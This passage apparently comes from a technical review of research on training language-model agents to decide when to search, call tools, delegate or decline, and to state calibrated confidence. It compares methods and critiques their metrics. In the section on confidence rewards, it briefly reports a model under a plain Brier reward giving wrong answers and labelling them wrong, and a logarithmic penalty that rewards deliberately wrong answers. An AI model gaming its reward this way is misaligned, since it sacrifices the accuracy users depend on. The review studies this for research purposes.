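In the version of AKBE with fixed examples, the model in training imitates rollouts generated by a model that had already finished GRPO training. Qwen3-4B's exact match was about one point lower with this version than with full AKBE on both kinds of question. Chen and colleagues conclude that the finished model's knowledge boundary overstated what the weaker model knew at the start of training, so the weaker model learned to skip searches it still needed.

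That is plausible, but the fixed examples also came from a different version of the model, and sampling from the current model can be better for training even when the labels are equally accurate. The boundary did move during AKBE training of Qwen2.5-7B. Between the first 40 steps and steps 201–240, the share of questions the model got right both with and without the tool rose by 4.2 percentage points, and the share it got wrong both ways fell by 5.8 points.

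Tang and colleagues' method, SAAS, provides a cleaner test because it uses the boundary to set penalties, not to select text for imitation. The model answers each question four times with search and four times without. The penalties are as follows:

- If at least two of the four answers without search are right, each search costs 0.05.
- If none is right without search but at least one is right with it, only searches beyond the fewest that led to a right answer cost 0.05 each.
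- In all other cases, searches are free.

The penalty applies only when the answer is fully correct, so the model can't raise its reward for a wrong answer by skipping a search. In the first stage of training, the model earns reward only for the quality of its answers, so that it learns to use search well. The second stage adds the penalty once the model's validation score stops improving.

| | Accuracy, outcome-only → SAAS | Searches per question | Share of questions answerable from memory on which it searched |
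|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5% → 45.8% | 2.26 → 1.13 | 100% → 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% → 48.7% | 2.94 → 0.97 | 100% → 45.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6% → 52.8% | 2.21 → 1.25 | 100% → 47.5% |

Qwen2.5-7B lost accuracy mostly on questions that require several facts. Its accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.6% on HotpotQA, a set of such questions, but changed by less than one point on the three simpler sets. SAAS therefore still removed some searches that the model needed.

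When the researchers introduced the penalties from the start, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy was only 40.9%. When they set the boundary from the untrained model and never updated it, accuracy was 42.8%. The lower accuracy supports tracking the boundary, but the number of searches also fell slightly, to 1.07. If the model had simply learned more facts, an outdated boundary should have left more searches unpenalized and led to more searching. The drop in accuracy could also be partly noise, since requiring three right answers without search instead of two reduced accuracy almost as much, to 43.7%.

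### Confident queries and useful steps

β-GRPO uses confidence to decide which rollouts to reward. It takes the lowest probability that the model gave to any token in its search query, and a right answer earns the reward only if this probability is above a threshold β. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, β-GRPO improved accuracy but saved few searches, and Qwen3-4B searched slightly more often on questions needing one fact.

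That isn't surprising, because the method measures the model's confidence in the query, not in its own answer. A model may be confident in a query when it could answer without searching, or unsure how to phrase one when it needs the information. Other methods, which directly reward models for the accuracy of their stated confidence, are closer to training a self-estimate.

HiPRAG evaluates each search step separately and penalizes unnecessary ones. This should identify waste more precisely than a single reward for the whole rollout, although Chen and colleagues note that it relies on outside models for the evaluation. Tang and colleagues, who developed a competing method, tested HiPRAG on Qwen2.5-7B. It had the highest accuracy in their main comparison, 49.8%, but made 2.19 searches per question and searched on every question that the model could have answered from memory. At least in this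 test, rewarding better steps had apparently not taught the model when to answer without searching.

### Separating the decision from the answer

AdaSearch trains the decision to search as a separate task. In the first stage, the model answers questions under two prompts, one that requires it to rely on memory and another that allows it to search. The reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

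In the second stage, the newly trained model answers each training question several times from memory. If at least half the answers are right, the question is labeled "yes", meaning the model can answer it alone. Otherwise it is labeled "no". The model then learns to reason about whether it knows the answer and to give the matching label. When a user asks a question, the model makes this decision first, then answers in a fresh context under the corresponding prompt.

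Lin and colleagues score the decisions with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is how often the model was right when it answered without searching. Recall is how often it didn't search when it could answer the question alone.

| | Exact match | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-3B** | | | | |
| Search-R1 | 38.1% | 0.1% | 39.0% | 0.0% |
| Charge of 0.05 per search | 33.2% | 47.3% | 36.1% | 76.8% |
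| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 54.0% | 45.1% | 68.8% |
| **Llama-3.2-3B** | | | | |
| Search-R1 | 40.7% | 2.1% | 47.3% | 1.1% |
| Charge of 0.05 per search | 36.2% | 53.4% | 41.4% | 79.0% |
| AdaSearch | 39.0% | 60.6% | 53.0% | 71.4% |

AdaSearch reduced searches by 34–38% compared with Search-R1 and kept more accuracy than the simple search penalty did. However, when the Qwen model judged that it could answer without searching, it was wrong more often than right.

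The paper reports an F1 of 23.1% for a version of Qwen trained never to search, the same as its exact match. But a model that never searches has a recall of 100%, and by the paper's formula its F1 averages about 36%. For Llama, the F1 should be 44% instead of the reported 29.6%. AdaSearch's F1 is still well above both corrected figures, but the margins are smaller than in the published table.

Reasoning before each decision made some difference. A version trained to give the label immediately had an F1 of 51.1% for Qwen and 55.6% for Llama. Lin and colleagues also tested a reward that gave a bonus for correct decisions, with labels from the model before any training. With this reward, Qwen's F1 was 51.3%, and they suspect the labels had gone out of date.

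### Stability, and questions with no good answer

KbPO, which Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Within?*, introduced, considers whether search is likely to work as well as whether the model knows the answer. To measure the model's knowledge, it samples N answers without search and calculates two numbers. Parametric certainty is the fraction that match the correct answer. Semantic stability is the average similarity between pairs of answers:

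σ = 2 ÷ [N(N − 1)] × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

Here eᵢ is a list of numbers representing the meaning of answer i, and the sum covers every pair. If the answers all mean the same thing, σ is close to 1.

A model can repeat the same mistake every time, so stable answers aren't necessarily accurate. KbPO therefore first sorts questions by certainty. It then selects the known questions with the most stable answers and the unknown questions with the least stable answers, to make the two groups easier to tell apart. This selection leaves out many questions that the model gets wrong with confidence, for example by naming a former office-holder, even though these are the cases where it most needs to learn that its confidence is misleading.

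During training, KbPO's reward depends on the agent's knowledge and the quality of the search results. If both are good, the agent should combine them. If only one is good, it should rely on that one, and if neither is, it should decline to answer. A language model judges which of these the agent did, and the reward rises or falls by a fixed amount depending on whether that was appropriate. Feng and colleagues report that KbPO outperformed strong baselines and reduced hallucination, but the mixed reward makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better self-knowledge.

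*KbSD* (2026) uses the same four situations but argues that a final reward gives too little guidance about the reasoning before it. A copy of the model receives hints about its certainty, its stability and the quality of the search results, and the original learns to reproduce that copy's reasoning without the hints. The gains increased with model size. If this training succeeds, the original would have learned to infer from the question what the hints revealed, which is close to learning to estimate its own reliability.

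### Training on pairs of attempts

Zeng and colleagues also used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Their version, K-DPO, drew pairs from repeated attempts at GSM8K training problems. In each pair, the preferred response made at most one call and the other made many.

On a test set made up mostly of GSM8K problems, ReTool-32B made 82.8% fewer calls and its accuracy rose by 3 points. Qwen3-8B made 22.7% fewer calls and gained 1 point. On harder problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 43.3% to 33.3% on AIME 2024 but rose from 26.7% to 33.3% on AIME 2025.

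In every K-DPO training pair, the preferred response makes fewer calls, and no pair trains the model to make a call it would otherwise miss. Zeng and colleagues describe the method as aligning the model's perceived knowledge with its actual knowledge, but the same results could come from the model becoming less likely to make calls in general, with no change in its estimate of its own knowledge.

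Penalizing tool-heavy attempts can also discourage tool calls too much. When Chen and colleagues replaced AKBE's imitation term with DPO, accuracy was higher than with GRPO for a while, but it collapsed after step 150. They think the preferred and rejected rollouts were so alike that the model learned to avoid the tool-call patterns common to both. K-DPO may have avoided this collapse by stopping early, since its results average checkpoints from steps 20, 40 and 60.

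Chen, Dong and Dou (2026), in *Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning*, tried to correct underuse as well. Their method, Tool-Light, trains a model to use a search engine and a code interpreter. It starts with fine-tuning on worked examples and a round of DPO that favours right answers with few calls. The model then attempts the questions again, and its success rate determines the next set of pairs:

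- On easy questions, the preferred attempt is a right one with few calls, and the rejected attempt is the wrong one with the most calls.
- On hard questions, the preferred attempt is the right one with the longest reasoning, and the rejected attempt is the wrong one with the shortest.

The pairs for hard questions should discourage the model from giving up too soon. Tool-Light did best after two rounds of this training, averaging 58.0% over ten sets of mathematical and factual questions, compared with 56.6% for Tool-Star, the best of the other methods. After five rounds, its average had fallen to 54.1%.

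The evidence that Tool-Light reduces underuse is weak. Its "necessity" score rises when other methods make more calls and fail, and falls when they make fewer calls and succeed. A model that never called a tool could never lose points, because no other method could make fewer calls, so the score would reward underuse. The training data also includes only questions that the original model got wrong without tools. An "easy" question is therefore one the model can solve with tools, so Tool-Light teaches the model more about how much to use tools than about whether to use them at all.

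### Treating a search as "I don't know"

Gul and colleagues introduced MASH in 2025 to train a model to recognise questions it can't answer on its own. The model learns to answer questions with a search tool and is penalised for using it. After training, a developer can treat any attempt to search as "I don't know".

*BAPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B to search with a reward for correctness alone, and the share of "I don't know" answers dropped sharply. Adding a reward for such answers exposed a trade-off with accuracy. Penalizing each search makes that extra reward unnecessary, because searching already brings more reward than guessing when a guess would probably be wrong and the search would probably succeed.

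Suppose search gives the right answer 90% of the time and carries a penalty of 0.1. A model that chooses well will search whenever its unaided accuracy is below 0.8, so an attempt to search indicates a lack of confidence. If the developer then removes the search tool, that lack of confidence can prompt the model to decline to answer.

The signal fails when search is unlikely to find the answer. Feng and colleagues use the example of a question about who shot an obscure Estonian short film from 1998. If the model has a 2% chance of guessing correctly and search raises this only to 5%, the improvement is too small to justify the 0.1 penalty for searching, so the training reward favors guessing. A developer would then wrongly take the lack of a search as a sign that the model knew the answer.

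Even where search usually works, a model's decision to answer without searching may be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In Lin and colleagues' experiment with the 0.05 charge, Qwen was right on 36% of the questions it answered without searching. A version trained to answer every question from memory was right on 23%, so the decision not to search was some evidence that an answer was right, but far too little to treat direct answers as reliable. A higher charge would make direct answers less reliable still, because a model that chooses well would then answer directly at lower confidence.

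Penalizing requests for help during training can therefore teach a model usable but limited self-knowledge. The model's decision to search shows only whether its estimated accuracy is above or below one threshold, which depends on the penalty and the tool used in training. A developer who wanted a stricter standard for declining to answer would have to retrain the model or find a more detailed estimate inside it.

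### Fewer calls as evidence of self-knowledge

Most of these studies measure success by whether a model makes fewer calls at about the same accuracy. This saves money, but a model can achieve it just by becoming less likely to call on any question, whether or not it knows the answer. If many calls make no difference to the answer, removing some at random will barely reduce accuracy. To show self-knowledge, a study must find that call rates fall more on questions the model can answer alone than on otherwise similar ones it can't.

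SAAS comes closer to this standard because it reports how often the model searched when it didn't need to. Qwen2.5-7B did so 29% of the time on TriviaQA and 78% of the time on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts. Without search, the model could answer 56% of the TriviaQA questions but only 9% of the MuSiQue questions. It may therefore have learned which kinds of question usually need a search, and so searched even on MuSiQue questions it could answer. That policy is sensible, but it doesn't require the model to know which particular facts it has learned.

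AdaSearch has the strongest evidence because its labels come from the model's own success rate and its scores count both needless and missed searches, but many of those labels would probably be the same for another model.

The experiments are also narrow. The search studies mostly used Qwen models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. AKBE, SAAS and AdaSearch were all tested with Wikipedia searches on the same seven question sets, which have short, fixed answers that a program can check. Zeng and colleagues tested larger models, but only on mathematics. These experiments don't show whether a model trained to skip needless Wikipedia searches would also make better decisions about when to use a calculator or a less reliable search engine.

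The kind of comparison between models that could test probes would also work for AdaSearch's separate decision stage. Researchers could train one copy of a model on labels based on its own success rate and another on labels from a different model of similar ability, then compare the copies' decisions on questions that only one of the two models can answer. If the first copy decided more accurately, that would be much better evidence that it had learned something about itself.

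## How a tool's reply changes the model's confidence

After a tool replies, the model can answer, make another call or respond with "I don't know". The choice depends on the model's chance of answering correctly now that the reply is in its context.

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores -1 and admitting ignorance scores 0. Another search carries a penalty of 0.05 and would raise the model's accuracy from 0.6 to 0.7. Answering now scores 0.20 on average and searching first scores 0.35, so the model should search. But if it wrongly estimates its current accuracy at 0.98, it will stop, because even a perfect search could add only 0.04, which is less than the penalty. Such overconfidence also means it will almost never admit that it doesn't know. This can happen even if the model's estimate was good before a tool call, because the tool's reply can raise its confidence without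 making its answer more likely to be right.

### Confidence in wrong answers

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, measured this effect in a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. They compared the model answering alone, the same model with a prompt that let it call a tool, and a copy trained with reinforcement learning to use the tool. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. For each set-up, they averaged the model's stated confidence over the questions that all three set-ups got wrong.

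Each cell below gives that confidence, followed by accuracy on the whole set.

| | No tool | Tool, prompting only | Tool, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Search** | | | |
| Natural Questions | 0.879, 15.5% | 0.901, 34.3% | 0.948, 43.1% |
| HotpotQA | 0.859, 18.7% | 0.911, 22.4% | 0.967, 27.4% |
| **Code** | | | |
| AIME 2024 | 0.968, 12.2% | 0.915, 4.4% | 0.868, 18.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.968, 15.7% | 0.904, 5.8% | 0.879, 19.8% |
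| MATH-500 | 0.971, 63.4% | 0.913, 48.6% | 0.890, 77.0% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often crashes or returns an error message, which is evidence that something is wrong. A search engine nearly always returns some text, whether or not it answers the question. The model may treat overlapping words as support for its answer, or treat the search itself as verification.

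### Is the tool responsible?

The experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the task, because the model used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics. Confidence without a tool also differed between the tasks, and for wrong mathematical answers it was already 0.97, so it could hardly rise. The two agents were also trained with different recipes, Search-R1 and SimpleTIR, but that can't fully explain the results, because confidence moved in the same directions when the researchers gave the model a tool by changing only the prompt.

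That prompt also made the model much worse at mathematics, so its confidence may have fallen because the attempts were visibly going badly. This fits the idea that error messages act as a warning, but it doesn't suggest that running code made the reasoning sounder.

A model can be more confident in its wrong answers and still be better calibrated overall if it makes fewer mistakes. On Natural Questions, the unaided model was right 15.5% of the time and about 88% confident when wrong, so it probably overestimated its accuracy by more than 70 points on average. The trained search agent was more confident when wrong but made far fewer mistakes, and its expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.53, or 53 points.

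A more controlled experiment supports part of the explanation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave two 8-billion-parameter models a passage containing the answer, either alone or with two unhelpful passages. The extra passages raised average confidence even when they were irrelevant to the question, and confidence became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. When the extra passages supported a wrong answer, confidence stayed about the same as with the correct passage alone, although the models should have been less confident. The task was the same throughout, so the added passages must have caused the change.

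The choice of model can affect calibration more than the choice of tool. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) tested agents on difficult research questions over a fixed collection of documents. With the same keyword search engine, calibration error was 69% for GPT-4.1 and 13% for o3. A better search engine reduced GPT-4.1's error to 55%. It seems to have done so mainly by helping the model find more answers. Confidence can also fall during a search. In the long research tasks that Li and colleagues studied, average confidence fell from 77% halfway through to 65% at the end, which was still above the agents' 31% success rate.

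Irrelevant search results can therefore inflate a model's confidence, but the type of tool has not been proven to be the main cause of the difference Xuan and colleagues found.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

An outcome-only reward ignores stated confidence. In 2025, Damani and colleagues proposed a reward called RLCR that includes it. The model states a confidence c with its answer and earns

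Y − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier penalty that Hathidara also used, which rewards honest confidence. An honest model with probability p of being right earns p² on average, so it always gains from becoming more accurate.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, explains why the penalty needs an upper limit. A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest confidence but has no limit. Under it, a model with a 50% chance of being right would score about −0.19 on average, and could raise its score to 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

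The Brier version avoids this, but Xuan and colleagues point out a remaining weakness. A right answer with zero confidence earns 0, the same as a wrong answer with zero confidence. When success is unlikely, the reward for trying is also small: an honest model with a 20% chance earns only 0.04 on average. They tried two remedies. One multiplies the Brier penalty by 1/3. The other, the margin-separated reward, is

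- right answer: 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − c)²]
- wrong answer: −β₂c²

The reward is now always at least 1 for a right answer and at most 0 for a wrong one. The table compares the three rewards, with both β weights set to 0.5 for illustration.

| Answer and stated confidence | Brier | Brier with penalty × 1/3 | Margin-separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 90% | 0.99 | 0.997 | 1.495 |
| Right, 10% | 0.19 | 0.73 | 1.095 |
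| Wrong, 10% | −0.01 | −0.003 | −0.005 |
| Wrong, 90% | −0.81 | −0.27 | −0.405 |

A hesitant right answer scores only 0.20 more than a hesitant wrong one under the plain Brier reward, but 1.10 more under the margin-separated reward.

With these weights, every value in the last column is 1.5 times the value beside it. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels this factor, so the two remedies would train a model almost identically. The remedies differ only if β₁ and β₂ give a different ratio of penalty to reward, or if β₁ and β₂ are unequal. If they are unequal, a model no longer earns the most reward by stating its true confidence. With β₁ twice β₂, a model with a 50% chance of being right would earn the most on average by stating 67%.

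### What the rewards achieved

Xuan and colleagues trained three search agents with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The trade-off is clearest in the results for Qwen2.5-3B. SimpleQA-verified is a set of factual questions from outside the training data.

| Qwen2.5-3B | Natural Questions: accuracy, ECE, AUROC | SimpleQA-verified: accuracy, ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, no confidence reward | 43.1%, 0.53, 0.60 | 34.8%, 0.61, 0.70 |
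| Brier | 22.3%, 0.09, 0.94 | 21.2%, 0.03, 0.98 |
| Brier with penalty × 1/3 | 44.5%, 0.31, 0.68 | 35.8%, 0.20, 0.74 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5%, 0.30, 0.70 | 36.6%, 0.19, 0.76 |

The plain Brier reward produced excellent confidence scores but halved accuracy on Natural Questions, apparently because the model learned to give wrong answers and label them as wrong. Both remedies preserved accuracy and removed much of the overconfidence. MASH's search penalty had little effect on calibration here, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.48.

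Even the margin-separated reward doesn't seem to have taught this model to state probabilities. Its ECE and Brier score on Natural Questions were both 0.303. Given its accuracy, this suggests that it almost always stated a confidence near 0 or near 100%, which amounts to a yes-or-no judgment of its own answer. That judgment was right about 70% of the time. It may help a user decide which answers to distrust, but it is little help in choosing the confidence level below which the model should search again.

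An independent comparison was less favourable to the margin-separated reward. In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with each reward and averaged the results over eight question sets.

| Accuracy, ECE | GRPO, no confidence reward | Brier | Margin-separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.0%, 0.52 | 36.7%, 0.19 | 33.5%, 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.6%, 0.48 | 36.8%, 0.13 | 33.8%, 0.34 |
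| Qwen3-4B | 36.0%, 0.57 | 32.6%, 0.19 | 35.9%, 0.30 |

The plain Brier reward substantially lowered accuracy only for Qwen3-4B, and the margin-separated reward lowered it for the other two models. The danger Xuan and colleagues identified is real, but it seems to depend on the model and the details of training.

Xu and colleagues also rescaled the confidence of the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B agent. This lowered its ECE to 0.15, better than with either reward, but its AUROC was only 0.54.

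Xuan and colleagues trained the agents on a fixed copy of Wikipedia, then tested whether the training carried over to the less controlled setting of live web search. They report better calibration than ordinary Search-R1, with accuracy within one percentage point. They also used the margin-separated reward to train a separate agent on mathematics with a Python interpreter. ECE fell from 0.69 to 0.57 on AIME 2024, from 0.69 to 0.52 on AIME 2025 and from 0.15 to 0.06 on MATH-500. The agent remained extremely overconfident on the AIME problems.

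### Admitting ignorance after a search

Search can also make models less likely to decline unanswerable questions. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search raised accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 24.0% but lowered the rate at which models correctly declined unanswerable ones by 12.8%. That rate fell most when the question left out necessary information, which no search could supply.

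Ordinary training doesn't correct this, because a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both receive a reward of 0. Adding a fixed reward for declining can make an agent decline far too often. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that even a reward of 0.05 led an agent without earlier search training to decline 99.9% of questions, because declining was easier to learn than searching well.

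Their method, AWA-RL, sets the reward separately for each question:

1. An ordinary search agent attempts the training questions, and the researchers estimate its success rate p on each one, with a minimum of 0.05.
2. They set the reward for declining at 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0.
3. During training, they compare the share of questions the agent declines in each batch with the share these estimates predict. If it declines too often, the reward for declining falls, reaching −1 if it declines everything. If it declines too rarely, the reward rises.

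The courage factor, γ, keeps the agent from giving up too easily. On a question with a 20% success rate, declining earns 0.80 when γ is 1 but only about 0.28 when γ is 0.2. Before the adjustment in the third step, the agent should answer when its chance of success is above 50% if γ is 1, or above about 25% if γ is 0.2.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning on worked examples of searching, averaged over three sets of questions that require several facts. Precision is accuracy on the questions the agent chose to answer.

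| | Right | Declined | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for declining | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% | 55.9% |
| Fixed reward of 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% | 64.9% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% | 66.2% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% | 73.8% |

With γ at 0.2, the agent's share of right answers fell by 2.3 percentage points and its share of wrong answers fell by 15.7 points. This is a net benefit if a wrong answer does at least 15% as much harm as a right one does good. With the fixed reward, the agent gave about as many wrong answers, but its share of right answers fell by 6.4 points. The researchers' combined score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and precision, rose from 0.556 to 0.585.

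Unlike MASH, which treats a request to search as "I don't know", this agent can search before it declines to answer, so it may have learned to judge whether the results support an answer. It may also have learned which kinds of question it usually gets wrong, since the reward depends on past success on each question, not on the quality of the evidence in a particular attempt.

### Stopping or calling again

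An agent can recognise that a reply is useless and still fail to act on that judgement. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* by breaking a search tool. Each HotpotQA question had its own small collection of paragraphs, and the agent could take up to eight actions per question. When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from another question's collection. Sometimes it recovered after one to three failures, so giving up at once was not always right.

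The researchers asked the agents to judge each result in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the question couldn't influence the agents' searches. The agents called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, Qwen3-8B stopped searching and answered on only 1 of 292 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on only 1 of 284, although it got 114 of those 284 right when the researchers made it answer at that point.

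An agent that runs out of steps may look as if it has learned from repeated failure. To rule this out, the researchers compared decisions made at the same step, after either only useless results or at least one useful result. None of the four open-weight models was more likely to answer after only useless results. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose decisions partly followed the evidence without help.

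Instructions mostly affected when the agents stopped. When told about the eight-action limit, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models often answered on the last action, and when the limit doubled, they waited until the sixteenth. They didn't stop in response to a running count of useless results. In a mode with longer reasoning, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions when the tool had failed completely. But when the tool would have recovered after two failures, the model gave up before seeing a real result on 47% of questions.

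The researchers then had the surrounding software make the agent answer after five consecutive results it judged useless. This raised success by 3 to 10 percentage points for the four open-weight models and Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged over working, failing and recovering tools. The agents judged results well enough for the rule to help, but a simple detector that counted the words a result shared with the question did about as well. The failures were artificial and easy to spot, and the agents got no credit for admitting they didn't know. With a completely broken tool, the smaller models were right only 15–17% of the time when they answered at the point where the rule would apply, so outside this test they should often have declined to answer.

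Training a model to search didn't solve the problem. When its tool was failing, Search-R1 used its whole budget on 45% of questions and answered from memory after one or two searches on another 27%. The opposite error is also common. *DoGBench* (2026) cites the SeekBench benchmark, where search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of attempts. An agent that habitually runs the same number of searches could make both errors, depending on how quickly the tool finds something useful.

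### Does better confidence improve the next decision?

The confidence rewards above apply to the final answer, but a model must decide whether to search again before it answers. Xu and colleagues therefore asked for confidence twice, once after the last search result and once after the answer. The earlier statement was better calibrated (it had a lower ECE) in all four models they compared. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, altering the activations behind the earlier statement changed the later one much more than altering the activations at the end of the answer did. The final confidence therefore seems largely to repeat a judgement the model made before answering. They trained the agent to make both statements more accurate but did not test whether it then chose its searches better.

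Zhang, Wan and colleagues asked agents to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favoured answering at 595 decision points, but it answered at just 32 of them (5%). Qwen2.5-7B's estimates did so at 2,443 points, and it answered at 267 (11%). Correcting the estimates would not have helped much unless the models also began to act on them.

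Evidence can also change a model's actions without changing its estimates. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models questions such as whether a share price would rise, and let them give a probability, search or decline. Showing the models a panel of market indicators increased how often they gave a probability from 6.5% to 54.0% of cases, but the probabilities barely moved. In a related test, an invented panel had the same effect as a real one. However, most of the probabilities were close to 50%, which is a fairly honest answer to such a question. With the full panel, the models gave a probability at least 15 points from 50% in only 7.5% of cases.

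Confidence guides some decisions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o's confidence on a question it had to answer predicted whether it would decline the same question when allowed to. The model made a single choice per question and had no series of tool results to weigh.

Better confidence estimates are easier to use when other software makes the decision. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) cites MediQ, a study of interactive medical diagnosis, as showing that they can improve accuracy when a system must choose between asking another question and answering. In Hathidara's household tasks, confidence training raised the success rate from 49% to between 56% and 66% among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence. Software could use these confidence estimates to decide when to call a person, but the training did not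 increase the number of tasks the agent completed.

Such software needs confidence scores that rank answers well, even if the scores are too high. *BrowseConf* (2025) found that a web agent's answers with 90–94% confidence were right at most 53% of the time, but that answers below 70% were almost never right, so software could safely send those low-confidence answers back for another attempt. On specialist medical questions, however, *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.41 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.49 for Kimi-K2.6, so searching only when these models were unsure would do no better than searching at random.

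Another approach is to reward the decision whether to search. Sun, Wu and Mao (2026), in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*, estimate how reliable a model's intermediate conclusions are from the probabilities it gives to their words. Each search earns a reward equal to the difference its results make to that estimate. A step without a search earns more if the model's conclusion was already reliable. Compared with HiPRAG, their 7-billion-parameter model made 21% fewer searches on questions needing one fact and 7% more on those needing several. Its average accuracy was 69.3%, compared with 67.2% for HiPRAG.

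This is the most direct evidence that a confidence signal can improve decisions about searching, though the signal is not the model's stated confidence and the model uses it only during training. The method may also reward searches that find misleading passages, since such passages can make a wrong conclusion more predictable. As with Search-R1, much of the saving probably came from fewer repeated searches, since the model still averaged 1.19 searches on questions needing one fact.

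## Delegating work to subagents and other models

The threshold for calling a tool also applies to handing part of a task to another model. But q, the chance of success with help, is harder to estimate because it depends on whether the orchestrator describes the work properly, whether the subagent does it correctly, and whether the orchestrator detects any errors.

Suppose an orchestrator would complete a subtask correctly 80% of the time by itself. When it delegates, its instructions contain everything the subagent needs 90% of the time. The subagent succeeds 90% of the time with complete instructions and always fails with incomplete ones. If the orchestrator accepts every report, delegation succeeds 81% of the time, barely more often than the orchestrator would alone. If it catches half of the wrong reports and redoes that work with its usual 80% success rate, delegation succeeds about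 89% of the time.

That calculation assumes that the subagent's failures are independent of the orchestrator's, which is unlikely if the subagent is a copy. If the orchestrator succeeds on 20% of the work it redoes, checking raises the overall success rate to only 83%. The orchestrator may also miss mistakes made by a copy of itself. In Kaddour and colleagues' coding tests, models that reviewed patches by copies of themselves were badly overconfident.

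### Reasons to delegate

| Reason | Example | What the orchestrator has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Passing a proof to a model that is better at mathematics | Its own chance of success and the helper's |
| Context | Having a subagent read 100 documents and return one page | How much the reading would crowd its own context |
| Speed | Having five subagents check ten suppliers each | Whether the parts can proceed independently |
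| Price | Passing routine edits to a cheaper model | Whether the cheaper model is good enough |

Only delegation for competence depends directly on a model's estimate of its own ability. A copy with the same tools and information has the same ability, so the orchestrator must gain something else from delegating to it, such as a fresh context or parallel work. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, for example, describes a product in which each subagent is another instance of Claude. Delegating to get a fresh context may still involve some self-knowledge, because a model would need to know how badly a long context affects its work.

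An orchestrator may delegate to save money even if it is better than its helper at everything. If a right answer is worth 1, an expensive model that is right 95% of the time at a cost of 0.20 nets 0.75 on average, while a cheaper model that is right 90% of the time at a cost of 0.02 nets 0.88. Willison (2026) passes on a tip from another developer, Jesse Vincent, to tell Claude Fable to use its own judgement to choose a less powerful model for smaller tasks. To do this well, Fable has to recognise which tasks are easy for weaker models. A sense of how difficult tasks are in general could be enough.

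### Choosing among other models

*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested delegation between 11 models from seven companies. Each model took a turn as orchestrator and could call the others up to ten times per task. The called model saw only the text of its subtask, so the orchestrator had to include anything that model needed from the conversation. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that can use tools; τ-bench, which simulates customer service under a company's rules; and the part of BFCL that tests function calls over several turns.

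The experiment had five conditions, which differed in what the orchestrator knew about the other models. In one, it had only their names. In three others, its prompt also described each model, using public sources, success rates from a separate set of tasks, or summaries by two outside language models. In the fifth, the orchestrator could look up the success rates with a tool instead of having them in its prompt.

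When given only their peers' names, the orchestrators delegated an average of 0.02 times per task on τ-bench, 0.17 on BFCL and 0.41 on GAIA. The table shows how often they chose the best peer, meaning the model with the highest success rate on the skill the orchestrator had mostly been using before the call.

| Information about the other models | Delegations scored | Went to the best peer | Delegations per GAIA task | GAIA score |
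|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 14.2% | 0.41 | 40.7% |
| Public sources, in the prompt | 227 | 7.5% | 0.28 | 39.5% |
| Success rates, in the prompt | 250 | 20.8% | 0.31 | 40.3% |
| Summaries by other models, in the prompt | 233 | 15.5% | 0.29 | 39.3% |
| Success rates, on request only | 122 | 29.5% | 0.19 | 40.8% |

Orchestrators that had only the names of the ten other models did little better than chance, which would find the best model about 10% of the time. When they could look up success rates, the share of scored delegations that went to the best model doubled, but they delegated much less often, so the number fell from about 48 to about 36. Gao and colleagues used those same success rates to define the best model, yet about 70% of delegations still went to a different one. Some of those choices may have been reasonable, because the skill an orchestrator has just been using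 isn't always the one the subtask requires.

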